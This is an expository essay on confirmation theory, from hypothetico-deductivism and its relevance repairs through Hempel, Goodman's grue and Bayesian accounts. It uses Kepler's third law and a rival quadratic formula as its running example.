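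Physicists faced a more serious version of the problem in the early nineteenth century, when some thought that light consisted of particles and others that it consisted of waves. If light consists of particles that travel in straight lines, a brightly lit disc should cast a uniformly dark shadow. Earman and Salmon report that when physicists looked, they found a bright spot in the middle. The wave theorists could deduce a growing list of such effects. According to the encyclopedia, many particle theorists kept their hypothesis and changed other assumptions until they could deduce the same facts. On the bare HD definition, they could then have claimed as much confirmation as their opponents. They did not, and it was fairly clear to everyone that they were repairing weaknesses. Duhem, who held a version of the HD view, concluded that its logic "is not the only rule for our judgments".

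### Counting only the relevant parts

In 1992 John Earman described hypothetico-deductivism as "very nearly a dead horse", but its defenders had reasons to try to revive it. Its main rival measures support by how far evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. Sprenger objects that scientists often agree on how strongly a result supports a theory while disagreeing about how probable the theory is, which suggests that support depends on some objective relation between the result and the theory. HD confirmation also works well for theories about unobservable things, provided the background knowledge k connects them with observable ones.

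The most successful repairs keep the deduction and add a test of which parts of the hypothesis it uses. Gerhard Schurz, in *Relevant deduction* (1991), distinguishes relevant deductions from merely valid ones by checking whether any part can be replaced. For example, "a is black" entails "a is black or b is heavy". The deduction stays valid if we replace "heavy" with "Norwegian" or any other predicate, so that part of the conclusion is irrelevant. Schurz applies a similar test to premises. Kepler's law and "Sirius has seven small planets" together entail Mars's period, but they still do if we replace the claim about Sirius with another claim. If we allow no replaceable parts in the premises or the conclusion, we can no longer tack claims about the planets of Sirius or the location of the Eiffel Tower onto a hypothesis.

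A statement can contain a replaceable part merely because of its wording. "Mars is red" and "Mars is red or Mars is red" are equivalent, but in the longer version we can replace one "red" without harm. Schurz therefore breaks statements down into their smallest relevant consequences before applying the test. Gemes (1998), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, traces some strange results of this approach. If we also let a report confirm whatever its consequences confirm, then a report that one object is a raven and another is neither a raven nor black confirms both "all ravens are black" and its denial. The report entails that if the second object is a raven, it is black, which follows from the generalization. It also entails that there are ravens and there are things that are not black, which follows from the denial.

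Gemes's own repair starts by distinguishing consequences that are part of a statement's content from those that merely follow from it. A consequence is a content part if every way it could be true, considering only the elementary facts it is about, can be filled out to make the original statement true. If the original statement is Kepler's law together with Mars's distance, "Mars's period is 1.881 years" is a content part. "Mars's period is 1.881 years or the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is not, since the tower's location could make it true even if Mars's period were different.

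Gemes then divides a theory into axioms that are non-overlapping content parts of it, and calls this a natural axiomatization. Evidence confirms an axiom only if no natural axiomatization of the theory lets us derive the evidence without that axiom's content. If the theory is "Kepler's law holds and Sirius has seven small planets", its axioms are those two claims. Mars's period follows from Kepler's law without the claim about Sirius, so it confirms only Kepler's law.

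Sprenger finds the definition hard to interpret intuitively and finds it unclear which axiomatizations should count as natural. Sprenger's alternative requires that a theory divide into parts, each of which a failed prediction would put at risk. If the predicted period of Mars had been wrong, Kepler's law would have been in doubt, but the claim about the planets of Sirius would not.

In 1998 Gemes thought the repair solved the technical problems but the underlying idea was unsound, because confirmation never extended to the untested parts of a hypothesis. By 2005 Gemes had noticed that the repaired definition, unlike the plain one, can safely be combined with the consequence condition. Mars's period then confirms Kepler's law and, through it, the prediction for Jupiter. It no longer confirms that Jupiter's period is 500 years, because "Mars's period is 1.881 years and Jupiter's is 500" divides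 into two axioms and the observation supports only the one about Mars. Gemes now calls hypothetico-deductivism viable but incomplete. It leaves out hypotheses that make an observation probable without entailing it, and the detective's inference that Smith is the murderer because Smith's fingerprints are on the gun.

### A law-violating hypothesis with no idle part

These repairs catch some hypotheses that contradict a known law. Suppose someone proposes that planets out to Mars have periods of a^1.5 and planets beyond Mars have the periods given by the quadratic. The periods of Venus, the Earth and Mars follow from the first half, and they still follow if we replace "given by the quadratic" with any other description. On Schurz's test the second half is idle, and on Gemes's definition it gets no support.

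The quadratic by itself has no such half, because all three of its coefficients contribute to each period. If we raise r by 0.1 and leave p and q alone, Mars's period grows by 0.23 years, the Earth's by 0.1 and Venus's by 0.05, so none of the three matches the observations any longer. If any of the observed periods had been different, the whole formula would have been wrong, so it also passes under Sprenger's alternative. Schurz's later and more general account, in *Relevance as difference-making* (2023), treats relevance as a matter of whether variations make a difference, and varying any single coefficient of the quadratic does.

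Nobody used what the quadratic implies beyond Mars to derive the three periods, so a critic could call that part of it idle. But nobody used what Kepler's law implies beyond Mars either, so the critic would have to call that part idle too, and the three planets would then support nothing about the rest of the solar system. Gemes's definition rules out dividing a hypothesis this way. "Every planet out to Mars obeys the formula" could be true while a planet farther out disobeyed it, so it is not a content part of "every planet obeys the formula".

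Kepler's formula with the added term c × (a − 0.723) × (a − 1) × (a − 1.524) is a harder case. With c = 0.026 it gives Jupiter a period of 13.7 years, the same as the hypothesis with two halves. The added term looks idle, since c can be any number without affecting the three periods. Schurz's test replaces predicates, but if we extend it to numbers, it identifies c as idle, as we want. But Kepler's own formula is the case c = 0, and if we write it out with "0 ×" in front of the brackets, it contains a replaceable number too. To reject only the rival, we would have to say that the short form of Kepler's law is the proper one and that no short form is available for its rival. That may be a good reason to prefer Kepler's law, but it is a preference for simplicity, which does not follow from the logic of relevance.

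Schurz has since turned to a stronger notion of support based on probability. In *Tacking by Conjunction, Genuine Confirmation and Bayesian Convergence*, Schurz (2020) applies it to idle conjuncts, to generalizations that fit past observations but predict a different pattern afterwards, and to speculations made up after the fact.

The quadratic causes the most trouble for the deductive repairs once the consequence condition is restored. The periods of Venus, the Earth and Mars confirm Kepler's law, and through it a period of 11.87 years for Jupiter. They also confirm the quadratic, and through it a period of 13.7 years. In 1998 Gemes accepted that evidence might confirm a claim and a rival to it, but thought there was good reason to reject a definition that let evidence confirm a claim and its own denial. Under the consequence condition, evidence that confirms both periods does exactly that,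 because "Jupiter's period is 13.7 years" entails "Jupiter's period is not 11.87 years". In 2005 Gemes suggested letting support pass only to the content of a hypothesis, not to everything that follows from it. That might block the denial, but 13.7 years is as much part of the quadratic's content as 11.87 is of Kepler's law, so the evidence would still confirm both periods.

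## Can the same observations support contradictory hypotheses?

Hempel proposed a consistency condition that would prevent observations of three planets from supporting two different periods for Jupiter. It requires an observation report that does not contradict itself to be compatible with all the hypotheses it confirms, taken together. It follows that such a report never confirms a hypothesis that contradicts it, which hardly anyone disputes. It also follows that the report never confirms two hypotheses that contradict each other. So if the periods of Venus, the Earth and Mars confirm Kepler's law, they cannot also confirm the quadratic.

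The condition limits what a single report can support. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend attacked a different condition, which requires new hypotheses to agree with theories scientists already accept.

### Hempel's reason and his own objection

Hempel valued the consistency condition because "it sets a limit, so to speak, to the strength of the hypotheses" that given evidence can confirm. A hypothesis is stronger the more it rules out. The plain HD definition sets no such limit, because it lets irrelevant claims be added to a confirmed hypothesis. A report that confirms Kepler's law also confirms both "Kepler's law holds and Sirius has seven small planets" and "Kepler's law holds and Sirius has no planets". Under the consistency condition, the report can confirm at most one of these.

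The consistency condition doesn't determine which hypothesis the observations confirm. It allows the three periods to confirm either the quadratic or Kepler's law, but not both. A definition of confirmation under which they confirm neither also satisfies the condition. Hempel points out that if "confirms" meant "entails", the consistency, entailment and consequence conditions would all hold. But then the three periods would confirm no formula that also covers Jupiter, and induction would be impossible.

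Hempel himself also raised an objection to the condition. A finite set of measurements of how one quantity varies with another may fit several mathematical functions. People naturally say that the measurements confirm each function, although the functions contradict each other. Kepler's formula and the quadratic are an example.

One could keep only the condition's undisputed consequence, that a consistent report never confirms a hypothesis that contradicts the report. Hempel found this awkward, because a report could then confirm each of two hypotheses without confirming their conjunction. A rule that whatever confirms two hypotheses also confirms their conjunction would fix this, but it would again prevent a report from confirming hypotheses that contradict each other. If the three periods confirmed both formulas, they would have to confirm the conjunction, which contradicts itself and is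 therefore incompatible with any report. Hempel kept the full condition, but listed concepts of confirmation that violate it among the questions still worth exploring.

### Raising a probability and making it high

Carnap called the objection about measurements "a clear refutation" of the condition, in a passage quoted in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation* (Huber, 2007). He distinguished two things people may mean when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. They may mean that it raises the hypothesis's probability, or that it makes the probability higher than some fixed value, such as one half.

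Suppose that one of four equally likely suspects committed a burglary, and a clue rules out everyone but Anna and Ben. The probability of guilt rises from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of them, so the clue has raised the probability of two hypotheses that contradict each other. But no clue could make both probabilities greater than 1/2, because the probabilities of incompatible hypotheses add up to at most 1. Hempel's ban on confirming contradictory hypotheses therefore holds if "confirm" means making a probability greater than 1/2, but not if it means raising a probability. Carnap concluded that Hempel had switched from one meaning to the other without noticing.

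Huber reads Hempel more charitably. A hypothesis is more plausible the less it claims, and more informative the more it claims. HD confirmation favours informative hypotheses, because whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms stronger ones. On Huber's reading, Hempel was drawn to both plausibility and informativeness, saw that they conflict and chose plausibility. High probability is one kind of plausibility and also satisfies the entailment condition, so there is no need to accuse Hempel of changing the subject.

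Huber grants that high probability satisfies the consistency condition only for pairs of hypotheses. Suppose the report is that exactly one of a thousand lottery tickets wins. Given this report, the hypothesis that any particular ticket loses has a probability of 99.9 per cent, but the thousand such hypotheses together contradict the report.

Carnap seems to be right that the same observations can support contradictory hypotheses in the weak sense of "confirm" that philosophers use, just as one clue can count against two suspects. In the stronger sense, observations confirm a hypothesis only if they make it more probable than not. The three periods cannot do this for both formulas, and they may not do it for either.

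### The satisfaction criterion

Hempel wanted a definition of confirmation that used only deductive logic and met all the conditions he had accepted. He based it on a suggestion from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had also pointed out to him that the consistency condition limits the strength of hypotheses. Hempel called this definition the satisfaction criterion.

To apply Hempel's criterion, we take the objects named in an observation report and work out what the hypothesis would amount to if only those objects existed. Hempel calls the result the development of the hypothesis for those objects. A report directly confirms a hypothesis if it entails this development. It also confirms anything that follows from the hypotheses it directly confirms. It disconfirms a hypothesis if it confirms the hypothesis's denial, and is neutral if it neither confirms nor disconfirms the hypothesis.

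Suppose the report is "Venus, the Earth and Mars are planets, and each orbits from west to east", and the hypothesis is "all planets orbit from west to east". If only Venus, the Earth and Mars existed, the hypothesis would amount to the claim that if Venus is a planet, it orbits from west to east, and the same for the Earth and Mars. The report entails this claim, so it directly confirms the hypothesis. It also confirms "if Jupiter is a planet, it orbits from west to east", because this follows from the hypothesis. This improves on HD confirmation, which gave no support to predictions about further cases. The satisfaction criterion also blocks irrelevant additions. The report entails nothing about whether Sirius has planets, so it does not confirm a conjunction that includes such a claim.

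The criterion also covers more complicated hypotheses, such as Hempel's example "everybody likes somebody". If a report names only Eva and Frank, the development of this hypothesis is "Eva likes Eva or Frank, and Frank likes Eva or Frank". The report "Eva likes Frank, and Frank likes himself" entails that development and therefore confirms the hypothesis.

The satisfaction criterion meets the consistency condition because every hypothesis a report directly confirms would be true in a miniature world containing only the objects named in the report. Since these hypotheses would all be true there together, neither they nor their consequences can contradict one another. This miniature world is always finite, because a report names a finite number of objects, so no report can confirm a hypothesis that requires infinitely many things to exist.

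The main limitation of the criterion, as of all inductive generalization, is that the hypothesis has to use the same vocabulary as the report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a description of spots seen through a telescope therefore neither confirms nor disconfirms Newton's law of gravitation by this criterion, because the law relates forces, masses and distances, even though such sightings were crucial evidence for it.

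Hempel assumed that one could define theoretical terms through observable ones and then replace them. "Magnet" might be defined as "thing that attracts every piece of iron", but it is hard to see how to define the force of gravity this way. Clark Glymour proposed letting auxiliary assumptions help the observation report entail instances of the hypothesis. For example, an astronomer could use Newton's second law of motion to calculate the force on Mars from its observed path, and then check whether that force agrees with the law of gravitation. According to the encyclopedia, several critics thought Glymour's version faced much the same difficulties as HD confirmation, partly because it also depends on auxiliary assumptions.

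### Grue

Goodman's best-known objection to Hempel's criterion uses only observable properties. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he introduced the word "grue". The web page *Goodman's original definition of grue* collects his exact wording, because most writers paraphrase it and philosophers have argued about the correct version. Let t be some moment, say the start of 2030. A thing is grue if and only if

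- someone examines it before t and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that stays in the ground until 2031.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. The two inferences have the same form, although only one seems reasonable. Goodman concluded that the form of the sentences cannot determine whether evidence confirms a hypothesis. Form does determine whether a deductive argument is valid, so "All emeralds are grue, and this is an emerald, so this is grue" is as valid as the corresponding argument about green.

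Hempel came to agree, adapting the example to ravens. He defined a thing as "blite" if someone has examined it before t and it is black, or if no one has examined it before t and it is white. He conceded that black ravens examined before t do not support "all ravens are blite", although his criterion implies that they do.

Hooker's *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel* showed that the criterion still satisfies the consistency condition, even though the same emeralds confirm hypotheses that predict different colours. Suppose the report is "a is an emerald, someone examined a before t, and a is green".

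1. If a were the only thing that existed, "all emeralds are green" would amount to "if a is an emerald, a is green". The report entails this, so it confirms that all emeralds are green.
2. Likewise, "all emeralds are grue" would amount to "if a is an emerald, a is grue". The report entails this too, because someone examined a before t and it is green. So it confirms that all emeralds are grue.
3. Suppose both hypotheses are true. An emerald that nobody examined before t would have to be both green and blue, which is impossible. The two hypotheses together therefore entail that someone examines every emerald before t.
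4. If a were the only thing that existed, "someone examines every emerald before t" would amount to "if a is an emerald, someone examines a before t". The report entails this as well, so it confirms that there are no emeralds that go unexamined until t.

The green and grue hypotheses do not contradict each other, because both are true in a world where every emerald has been examined before t. They seem to conflict because we assume that some emeralds will still be in the ground at t, an assumption that the observation report does not include.

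Goodman's earlier version of the puzzle, from 1946, which Huber describes in *Confirmation and Induction* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), relies on similar extra knowledge. Someone draws one marble a day from a bowl for the ninety-nine days up to VE Day, the end of the Second World War in Europe, and every marble is red. Let "S" mean "drawn by VE Day and red, or drawn later and not red". All ninety-nine marbles are red and S, so they seem to support both "marble 100 is red" and "marble 100 is S". These predictions conflict only because we know that marble 100 is drawn after VE Day. If we also record that each of the ninety-nine marbles was drawn by VE Day, the same reasoning supports "marble 100 is drawn by VE Day", which we know is false.

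So Hempel's criterion is consistent, but it has a serious fault. A report of one green emerald examined before t confirms that everything is examined before t, because the only object in the report has been examined. The same report therefore confirms any claim about things that are not examined before t, such as that they are all blue or all made of cheese. These claims are compatible with one another only because they would all be true if there were no such things. Hooker adds that if t is a few hours from now, the criterion gives no way to choose between carefully worded hypotheses about tomorrow. Skeptics about reasoning from past to future could use this result, although confirmation theory was meant to answer their doubts.

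Suppose we add to the report that b is an emerald in a safe that nobody will open before t. The development of each hypothesis now covers b, but the report entails neither that b is green nor that b is grue, so it confirms neither hypothesis. To confirm "all emeralds are green", we would have to add that b is green, which means finding out the colour of an emerald that nobody examines before t. The criterion therefore either supports the claim that no unexamined emeralds exist or, once the report mentions one, doesn't help us predict its colour.

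The same is true of Kepler's formula and the quadratic. Suppose observation reports may use the terms "orbit size" and "period". The data for Venus, the Earth and Mars then confirm both "every planet's period fits Kepler's formula" and "every planet's period fits the quadratic". The formulas agree at only three orbit sizes, so the two statements together imply that no planet has any other orbit size, and the data confirm this too. If an astronomer then discovers Jupiter and measures its orbit size but not its period, the enlarged report confirms neither formula. Merely discovering a planet would therefore remove all the support that the three periods had given Kepler's law, which is absurd.

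### The better record of past use

Goodman's remedy relies on how people have reasoned in the past. People project a hypothesis if they adopt it when some of its cases have turned out as it implies and others remain unexamined. They have projected hypotheses about green things many times and hypotheses about grue things almost never, so "green" is, in Goodman's terms, much better entrenched.

Goodman's rule compares hypotheses that have some support, that no observation has refuted and that still have unexamined cases. If two of them conflict and one uses much better entrenched terms, it overrides the other, unless it conflicts with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. We may not project an overridden hypothesis. The requirement of unexamined cases supplies the assumption missing from the report about the emerald. If the rule applies at time t, there is an emerald that nobody has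 examined by then. "All emeralds are green" implies that this emerald is green, and "all emeralds are grue" implies that it is blue. The first hypothesis overrides the second, so we should expect the emerald to be green.

The rule also excludes the quadratic for most people today. Astronomers have projected Kepler's relation between orbit size and period for four centuries, applying it to planets, comets and, with different constants, moons. Nobody has a record of projecting T = −0.127 + 0.763a + 0.364a². Since Jupiter exists and the two formulas give it different periods, they conflict, and Kepler's formula overrides the quadratic even if nobody has timed Jupiter's orbit. It also overrides every formula made by adding to it a term that is zero for Venus, the Earth and Mars but not for other planets.

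However, the remedy favors Kepler's formula here because the formula is already an established law. Kepler could not have relied on its record in 1619, and neither can someone today who has only the data for the three planets. They would have to compare more general terms, such as "varies as a power of" and "is a quadratic function of". Both have excellent records; the height of a thrown ball, for instance, is very nearly a quadratic function of time. Goodman's rule is to project neither hypothesis if neither overrides the other. The remedy handles grue well, but in this example it mostly repeats the check against known laws.

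*Induction and Confirmation* points out that Goodman's problem is closely related to the ordinary practice of fitting curves to data. Scientists often choose the simplest curve, but Goodman argued that what counts as simple also depends on the language one starts from. The most common objection to his remedy is that it depends on language in the same way.

### Does it matter which language we speak?

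Goodman showed that the definition of "green" mentions a time if we start from different basic words. This was his answer to the common first reaction that "grue" is a bad term because its definition mentions a time. He defined a thing as "bleen" if and only if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or nobody examines it before t and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words could then define a thing as green if and only if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.

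Critics therefore objected that Goodman's rule makes good reasoning depend on the language people happen to use. If a community had always projected "grue", the rule would tell its members to expect the next emeralds to be blue. Goodman accepted this dependence but denied that it was on particular words. The rule depends on which things people have grouped together in their predictions, so the record of past predictions using "green" also counts for the French word "vert". He also held that we justify particular inferences by rules, and the rules by the inferences we are prepared to accept, and that no further justification is available. This describes quite well how people settle disputes about induction, but it gives no reason to expect our habits to lead to true predictions.

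Many philosophers preferred to say that green things really resemble one another and grue things do not. But it is hard to say which groupings are natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Colin Howson: water is solid below 0 °C and liquid above it, and nobody thinks this makes water an unnatural kind. It is not obvious why a threshold in time should be less acceptable than one in temperature.

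In practice, the two languages are less symmetrical than the definitions suggest. Chemists and physicists can explain how traces of chromium make emeralds green by affecting the light that reaches our eyes. A speaker who wanted to treat "grue" as basic would have to rewrite much of chemistry and optics in similar terms. This is a good reason to prefer "green", but it depends on particular facts about emeralds and light, not on the history of the word.

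### New terms and old habits

Goodman anticipated the objection that requiring a good record of past use would prevent scientists from ever introducing terms such as "radioactive". The rule excludes a hypothesis only if a better entrenched one conflicts with it and overrides it, so new terms alone are not enough to exclude it. When the first physicists generalized about radioactive substances, there was often no such rival.

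New terms can also inherit entrenchment from more general ones. Suppose a chemist discovers a new element, names it, and finds that three samples melt at the same temperature. The name is new, but people have long projected hypotheses in which samples of one chemical element share a melting point. The name therefore starts with some of the entrenchment of "chemical element". A rival hypothesis, that samples melt at this temperature only if someone tests them before 2030, has no comparable advantage.

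The objection that the rule is conservative is harder to answer completely. Goodman can reply that the rule applies only where the observations leave a choice, so entrenchment never protects a refuted hypothesis. Astronomers projected hypotheses about circular orbits for centuries, but once Kepler found that circles did not fit Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars, that long record no longer mattered.

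But the observations can also fit both a familiar law and a better one. In 1687 Kepler's formula had been in use for almost seventy years, while Newton's correction for the planets' masses was new and too small to detect. If an astronomer had considered only the planets' measured periods and orbit sizes, Kepler's formula would have overridden Newton's because it was much better entrenched. Goodman could say that this verdict was right for the evidence considered and would change as soon as better measurements refuted the exact form of Kepler's law. That is a fair reply, but the rule that excludes the quadratic would still have excluded Newton's correction until those measurements arrived.

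## Probability: what separates hypotheses that fit equally well

Goodman's rule determines only whether we may project a hypothesis, while probabilities can also express how much more seriously to take one hypothesis than another. Bayesians represent degrees of belief or support as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Norton (2009), in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, grants that the Bayesian account of confirmation is now the leading one in the philosophy of science, although most of the chapter consists of objections to it.

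### The same factor for every hypothesis that fits

The prior probability of a hypothesis h, written P(h), is its probability before we take the evidence e into account. Its posterior probability, P(h|e), is its probability given e. Both take the background knowledge k for granted. They are related by

P(h|e) = P(h and e)/P(e).

If h entails e, then h cannot be true without e, so "h and e" has the same probability as h alone. In that case

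P(h|e) = P(h)/P(e).

The evidence therefore multiplies the probability of h by 1/P(e). Earman and Salmon present this as the kernel of truth in the hypothetico-deductive method. As long as neither P(h) nor P(e) is 0 or 1, a hypothesis becomes more probable whenever one of its consequences turns out to be true, and the increase is larger if the consequence was unexpected. But P(e) is the same for every hypothesis. All hypotheses that entail e, including those that contradict an established law, therefore become more probable by the same factor, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two of them does not change.

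Let e be the report of the periods of Venus, the Earth and Mars, with their orbit sizes in k. Suppose that someone who has never heard of Kepler's law gives it a prior probability of 0.01 and gives the quadratic 0.0001. That leaves 0.9899 for all other possibilities together, and suppose that these give e a probability of 0.01. The figures are invented, but others would show the same pattern. The probability of e is

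0.01 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9899 × 0.01 = 0.019999,

which is almost exactly 1/50. Both formulas therefore become about fifty times more probable. Kepler's law rises to 0.50 and the quadratic to 0.005, so the law is still a hundred times more probable than its rival. The other possibilities together fall to 0.495. Some of them also entail e, such as Kepler's formula with an added term that is zero for the three planets, and each of these rises fiftyfold too.

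If the person already accepts Kepler's law and gives it 0.99, with 0.0001 for the quadratic and 0.0099 for the rest, the probability of e is 0.990199, and the quadratic rises only from 0.0001 to 0.000101. The three periods still raise its probability by about one per cent, even though it contradicts a law the person is nearly certain of. The quadratic remains improbable because its prior is low, since giving Kepler's law 0.99 leaves only 0.01 for all its rivals together.

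To change the ratio between two hypotheses, we need evidence that they do not both predict equally well. Alan Hájek and James Joyce, in *Confirmation*, give the general relation, which in the notation used here is

P(h₁|e)/P(h₂|e) = [P(e|h₁)/P(e|h₂)] × [P(h₁)/P(h₂)].

The likelihood, P(e|h), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For the three planets, Kepler's law and the quadratic both have a likelihood of 1, so the likelihoods cancel out. Suppose astronomers then report that Jupiter's period is between 11.8 and 11.9 years. Kepler's law predicts this. If the quadratic is true, the real period is 13.7 years and the astronomers have made a gross error, to which we may assign a probability of one in a million. We assume the report has a probability of 0.1 under the other possibilities.

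| Hypothesis | Prior | After Venus, the Earth and Mars | After Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's law | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| The quadratic | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.000000009 |
| Everything else | 0.9899 | 0.495 | 0.09 |

Kepler's law is now a hundred million times more probable than the quadratic. For the sealed wheel, more notebook entries cannot change the relative probability of the two hypotheses, because both entail every entry. Opening the box would change it at once.

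These calculations assume that we don't already know the periods. If we already know e, then P(e) is 1 and e cannot raise the probability of any hypothesis. Clark Glymour raised this as an objection to the Bayesian account, citing the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about long before Einstein's theory explained it. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested that the theory gained probability from Einstein's discovery that it entailed the anomaly. Earman and Salmon reply that we would still count the anomaly as evidence even if historians found that Einstein had seen the entailment while writing down the equations. The alternative is to ask what probability e would have had for someone who did not know it. The figures above were calculated this way for the planets, but it is often hard to say what such a person would have believed.

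### Why a rise may not reach the predictions

The table illustrates Carnap's distinction between raising a probability and making it high. The three periods raise the quadratic's probability fiftyfold but leave it very low. A medical test can do the same, as Hájek and Joyce point out. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test always detects it but is also positive for 2% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.0001 to 0.005, just as the three periods do for the quadratic. It also lowers the probability that the person is healthy from 0.9999 to 0.995, which is still very high. So evidence can count against a hypothesis that we should go on believing.

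The consequence condition says that evidence supporting a hypothesis also supports whatever follows from it. Under this condition, the three planets supported two different periods for Jupiter. The condition fails when "confirm" means "raise the probability", as Earman and Salmon show with a chess tournament among ten players who are equally likely to win. Five players come from out of town, three of them women, and the five local players include two women and two senior men. Learning that a woman won raises the probability that the winner is from out of town from 1/2 to 3/5. But it lowers the probability that the winner is from out of town or a senior from 7/10 to 3/5, even though the second claim follows from the first.

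The same thing can happen to the quadratic. Suppose that, whatever the periods of the three inner planets are, the other possibilities give Jupiter a one per cent chance each of a period near 13.7 years and a period near 11.87. Before the evidence, the probability of a period near 13.7 years is 0.0001 from the quadratic plus 0.0099 from the rest, or 0.0100. Afterwards it is 0.0050 plus 0.0049, or a little less than 0.0100. The quadratic has become fifty times more probable, but its prediction for Jupiter is no more probable than before. The probability of a period near 11.87 years rises from 0.02 to 0.505.

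This improves on the deductive accounts, which could not credit a prediction without crediting its rivals equally. But the result depends on the figures. If the other possibilities gave a period near 13.7 years only a 0.1 per cent chance, the hypothesis's probability would rise about fivefold, from 0.0011 to 0.0055.

### A prior of exactly zero

If we went further and gave a probability of exactly zero to every hypothesis that contradicts a known law, no observation could ever raise that probability, because zero divided by P(e) is zero. Assigning zero amounts to putting the law into k, as the consistency clause of the hypothetico-deductive definition does.

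An astronomer in 1650 who gives the exact form of Kepler's third law a probability of 1 must give 0 to anything that contradicts it, including Newton's later correction for the planets' masses. If better instruments then measure Jupiter's period as two days shorter than Kepler's formula predicts, the astronomer must blame the instruments every time. If the astronomer also thinks errors of that size are impossible, the measurement has a probability of 0, and P(h|e) is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

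An astronomer who gave the exact law a probability of 0.99 and the correction 0.0001 would not have this problem. Three independent measurements, each a hundred times more probable under the correction than under the exact law, would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by a million, making the correction about a hundred times more probable than the law. Norton compares the effect of a zero prior to the reasoning of a conspiracy theorist who gives the innocent explanation of a disaster no chance of being true, and so takes each failure to find the secret agency as further proof of how well it hides.

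Norton points out that even the obvious advice, to give zero prior probability only to contradictions, would have been too strict for Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons radiated energy in some processes but, contrary to the accepted theory of electricity, did not in others. A hypothesis that nobody has thought of has no prior at all. Norton's example is Einstein's claim that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion. Bayesians answer that inventing hypotheses is a matter of discovery, which no logic of evidence can be expected to do. This is fair, but it means that physicists in 1905 had to change their probabilities by some method other than the Bayesian rule.

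### Carnap's zero for universal laws

Carnap ran into the opposite problem, that established laws have a probability of zero. In *On Inductive Logic* (Carnap 1945), probability is a logical relation between two sentences, a kind of partial entailment. If the probability of h given e is 3/4, then h is true in three quarters of the possible cases in which e is true, counting each case by its assigned weight.

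If there are only three planets, and each either orbits from west to east or does not, there are eight possible cases. If all eight have equal weight, learning that two planets orbit from west to east leaves the probability that the third does at 1/2. Carnap therefore gave equal weight to the possible totals (none, one, two or three planets orbiting from west to east), and then divided each weight equally among the cases with that total. The case in which all three orbit from west to east gets 1/4, and the case in which only the first two do gets a third of 1/4, or 1/12. The probability that the first two do is then 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and the probability that the third does, given the first two, is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. As Huber notes, this weighting makes it possible to learn from experience.

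With N planets there are N + 1 possible totals, so the law that all N orbit from west to east starts with a probability of 1/(N + 1). After n favourable observations and no exceptions, its probability is (n + 1)/(N + 1). Eight favourable planets out of a thousand give 9/1001, or under one per cent, and eight out of a million give about nine in a million. For an infinite domain Carnap took the limit as N grows, which is zero for any finite n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists this among the problems with Carnap's account, since a physicist may well want to give a law a positive probability. Evidence also can't separate a true law from a false one in such a system while both fit the data, because both probabilities start at zero and stay there.

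Popper thought that every universal law has probability zero in an infinite universe. His argument assumes that the instances of a law are equally probable and independent of one another. If each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that a thousand all hold is about 0.00004, and it falls towards zero as we add more. But independence means that no number of favourable instances makes the next one more probable, so anyone who thinks that we learn from experience will reject the assumption. Earman and Salmon add that rejecting it doesn't require supposing that one instance causes another. They also remark that giving a law probability zero is hardly sceptical, because it means being certain that an exception exists somewhere.

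Dropping independence is not enough to give a universal law a positive probability, as Carnap's example of the planets shows. The probability that the next planet orbits from west to east, given that all earlier ones did, rises through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards 1. The probability that the first N all do is the product of these fractions, which is 1/(N + 1) because each numerator cancels the previous denominator. The fractions approach 1 too slowly to stop this product from tending to 0 as N grows, so the law has probability 0 for an unlimited series of planets.

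Carnap replied that when we call a law well confirmed, we are talking about its next unobserved instance. After eight favourable planets and no exceptions, the probability that the ninth conforms is 9/10, and after a thousand it is 1001/1002. This is often enough, since someone planning a voyage to Jupiter relies on Kepler's law for a few orbits, not for every planet in an infinite universe. The probability that a long run of new cases conforms is much lower. After eight favourable planets, the chance that the next hundred all conform is 9/109, or about 8 per cent. A worse difficulty is that a refuted law can score higher than an unrefuted one. If 999 planets out of a thousand conform and one does not, the law is false, yet the next planet conforms with a probability of 1000/1002, compared with 9/10 for an unrefuted law with eight instances.

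Jaakko Hintikka's systems, from 1966 onwards, avoid giving universal laws zero probability by assigning some probability to general statements first and dividing the rest among individual cases. A simple version for the planets gives 1/3 each to "all orbit from west to east", "none do" and "some do and some do not", and divides the last share in Carnap's way. In an infinite domain, n favourable observations have a probability of 1 under the first statement, 0 under the second and 1/(n + 1) under the third. The law that all planets orbit from west to east therefore has a posterior probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.9 after eight planets. Holm (2013) instead proposes a rule that corrects the inductive method itself as uniform evidence accumulates, so that universal laws can have positive probabilities in infinite domains.

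Norton objects that a positive prior is no more neutral than a prior of zero. In the simple version of Hintikka's system, observing a thousand planets that obey a law is enough to make us 99.9 per cent sure that infinitely many others do too. Norton reports that Richard Jeffrey found this sort of result too close to jumping to conclusions. We also cannot give every possible law a positive prior. At most ten mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so we could list all those with a positive probability. But an infinite series of objects can have or lack a property in more ways than any list can contain. The choice of priors therefore determines in advance which regularities we can learn.

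### Idle additions, weighed

If Kepler's law entails the three periods, so does the conjunction "Kepler's law holds and Sirius has seven small planets", and the equal-factor result applies to it too. Suppose the claim about Sirius has a probability of 0.001 and is independent of everything else in the example. The conjunction's probability then rises fiftyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0005.

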